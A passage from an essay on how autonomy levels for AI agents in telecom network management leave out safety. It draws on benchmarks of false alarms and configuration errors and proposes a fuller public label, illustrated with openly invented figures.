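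Another test found far more false alarms. *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 faulty networks and 40 healthy ones. Agents based on two advanced models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, reported a fault in almost every healthy network. Giving them TypoNet, a tool that uses formal logic to connect faults with symptoms, cut false alarms by a factor of two to three. If the false alarm rate was close to 100% before, the agents must still have reported a fault in a third or more of the healthy networks.

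The tool also made GPT-5.6 Sol better at locating real faults. The model's score rose from 0.672 to 0.757 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing a faulty device and blaming a healthy one.

The two tests used different agents, networks and instructions, so it isn't clear why one found false alarms in at most 24% of healthy networks and the other in nearly all of them. An agent may also be more likely to report a fault when its task is to name the faulty device than when it can reply that the ticket is mistaken. Whatever the reason, an operator can't assume that a benchmark's error rate will hold in its own control room.

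Diagnosing a network is safer than changing it, because a wrong diagnosis harms nobody until someone acts on it. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested agents that make changes, recording 3,840 attempts at 480 configuration tasks. In one task, the agent had to coordinate settings on several routers to send traffic for particular addresses along particular routes. The agents could inspect the network, change it, run checks and correct their mistakes before submitting. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved, and an agent passed a task only if it passed every test.

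Agents based on the strongest models solved many of the tasks, but their reliability varied between settings. Weaker agents often failed for reasons that had little to do with networking, such as straying from the instructions, planning badly or giving up after an unexpected response. Liu and colleagues think that few operators would let such an agent configure a live network directly, and that this caution is justified.

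An agent can also complete its task but cause damage in the process, for example by restoring one link with a change that breaks another. Some benchmarks therefore score safety separately. *NetArena* (2025) had agents repair broken links and faulty forwarding rules, and counted a change as safe only if it improved the network without introducing a new problem. Its agents used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* uses formal verification to check the whole repaired network against its specification, which can reveal damage far from the original fault.

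An agent's safety also depends on the conditions it works under. *CTBench* (2026), a benchmark for telecom troubleshooting, separates cases in which one permitted command reveals the fault from cases in which that command is unavailable and the agent has to infer the cause from indirect evidence. An operator would face the second kind whenever monitoring fails together with the network. An error rate measured with every tool working could therefore be much too optimistic for these outages, when the operator most needs the agent.

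### Does a taxonomy need to cover safety?

A defender of the levels could reply that a taxonomy shouldn't be expected to measure safety, just as a driving licence shows which vehicles someone may drive without listing her near misses. SAE International's guiding principles for J3016 include that it should be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". If a level included an error rate, every update could change a feature's level and the legal duties of the person using it.

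For cars, this defence mostly works. The levels can leave safety out in countries that apply rules such as the new UN ones, which cover it separately. Those rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task, so who does the driving determines whether a system is covered, not whether it is safe enough. A manufacturer can't satisfy the rules by announcing that its feature is at Level 4.

Network operators use the levels as targets. TM Forum presents its scale as a way for them to "measure their progress". By November 2024, more than 60 companies had signed its Autonomous Networks Manifesto, a pledge to work rapidly toward Level 4. SAE International, which publishes the levels for vehicles, doesn't ask any manufacturer to reach Level 4.

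Suppose a manager has promised Level 4 in fault management by December. Her system chooses the right repair 99% of the time, and the engineers who approve each repair catch most of its mistakes. She could remove the approval step now, or first spend another year improving the system to 99.9%. The system would be rated Level 4 either way, but she would miss the deadline if she waited.

The manager has other reasons to be careful. Her company loses customers and sometimes faces penalties when there are outages, and she probably has an availability target. But wide outages are rare enough that a bad decision can look good for a while. At an average of one a year, she has a better than one-in-three chance of getting through the first year without any. She might well get a certificate and a promotion before the first one happens.

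### What a fuller label would state

TM Forum could keep its levels as they are and publish other facts next to them. For the repair of radio faults, a fuller label might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario and level | Repair of radio faults, Level 4 |
| People's duties | Approve any repair that affects more than one site, and take over unfinished repairs within 15 minutes |
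| Conditions | Neighbouring cells below 60% of capacity, with no crew on site |
| Failed repairs | 9 of 12,000 in the past year |
| False repairs | Proposed at 20 of 1,000 healthy test sites |
| Worst credible error | Emergency calls fail around one site until a neighbouring cell takes over |
| Reach | One site at a time with no access to the core, enforced by a separate program |
| Evidence | A safety case that an outside assessor reviewed in March |
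| Attack | Testers tried false tickets, forged alarms and stolen passwords |
| Updates | Valid for the current model only, with all tests repeated before a new one acts alone |

The entry for reach probably matters most, because it would stay true even if the agent were much worse than its record suggests. The operator would have to renew the figures after each major update, but the level and the duties would rarely change.

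Operators would have some fair objections. Publishing a detailed account of which attacks succeeded would help the next attacker, so the full version might have to go to the regulator and only a summary to the public. The error rates would also need common definitions, because otherwise an operator that counts a repair as failed only if customers lose service for an hour will look better than one that counts every failed restart.

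Small operators would be at a disadvantage as well. An operator with nine failures in 12,000 repairs can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.13%. An operator with no failures in 200 repairs can be equally confident only that its rate is below about 1.5%. If both had bought the same system from the same vendor, they could pool their results, but only to the extent that their networks and conditions were alike.
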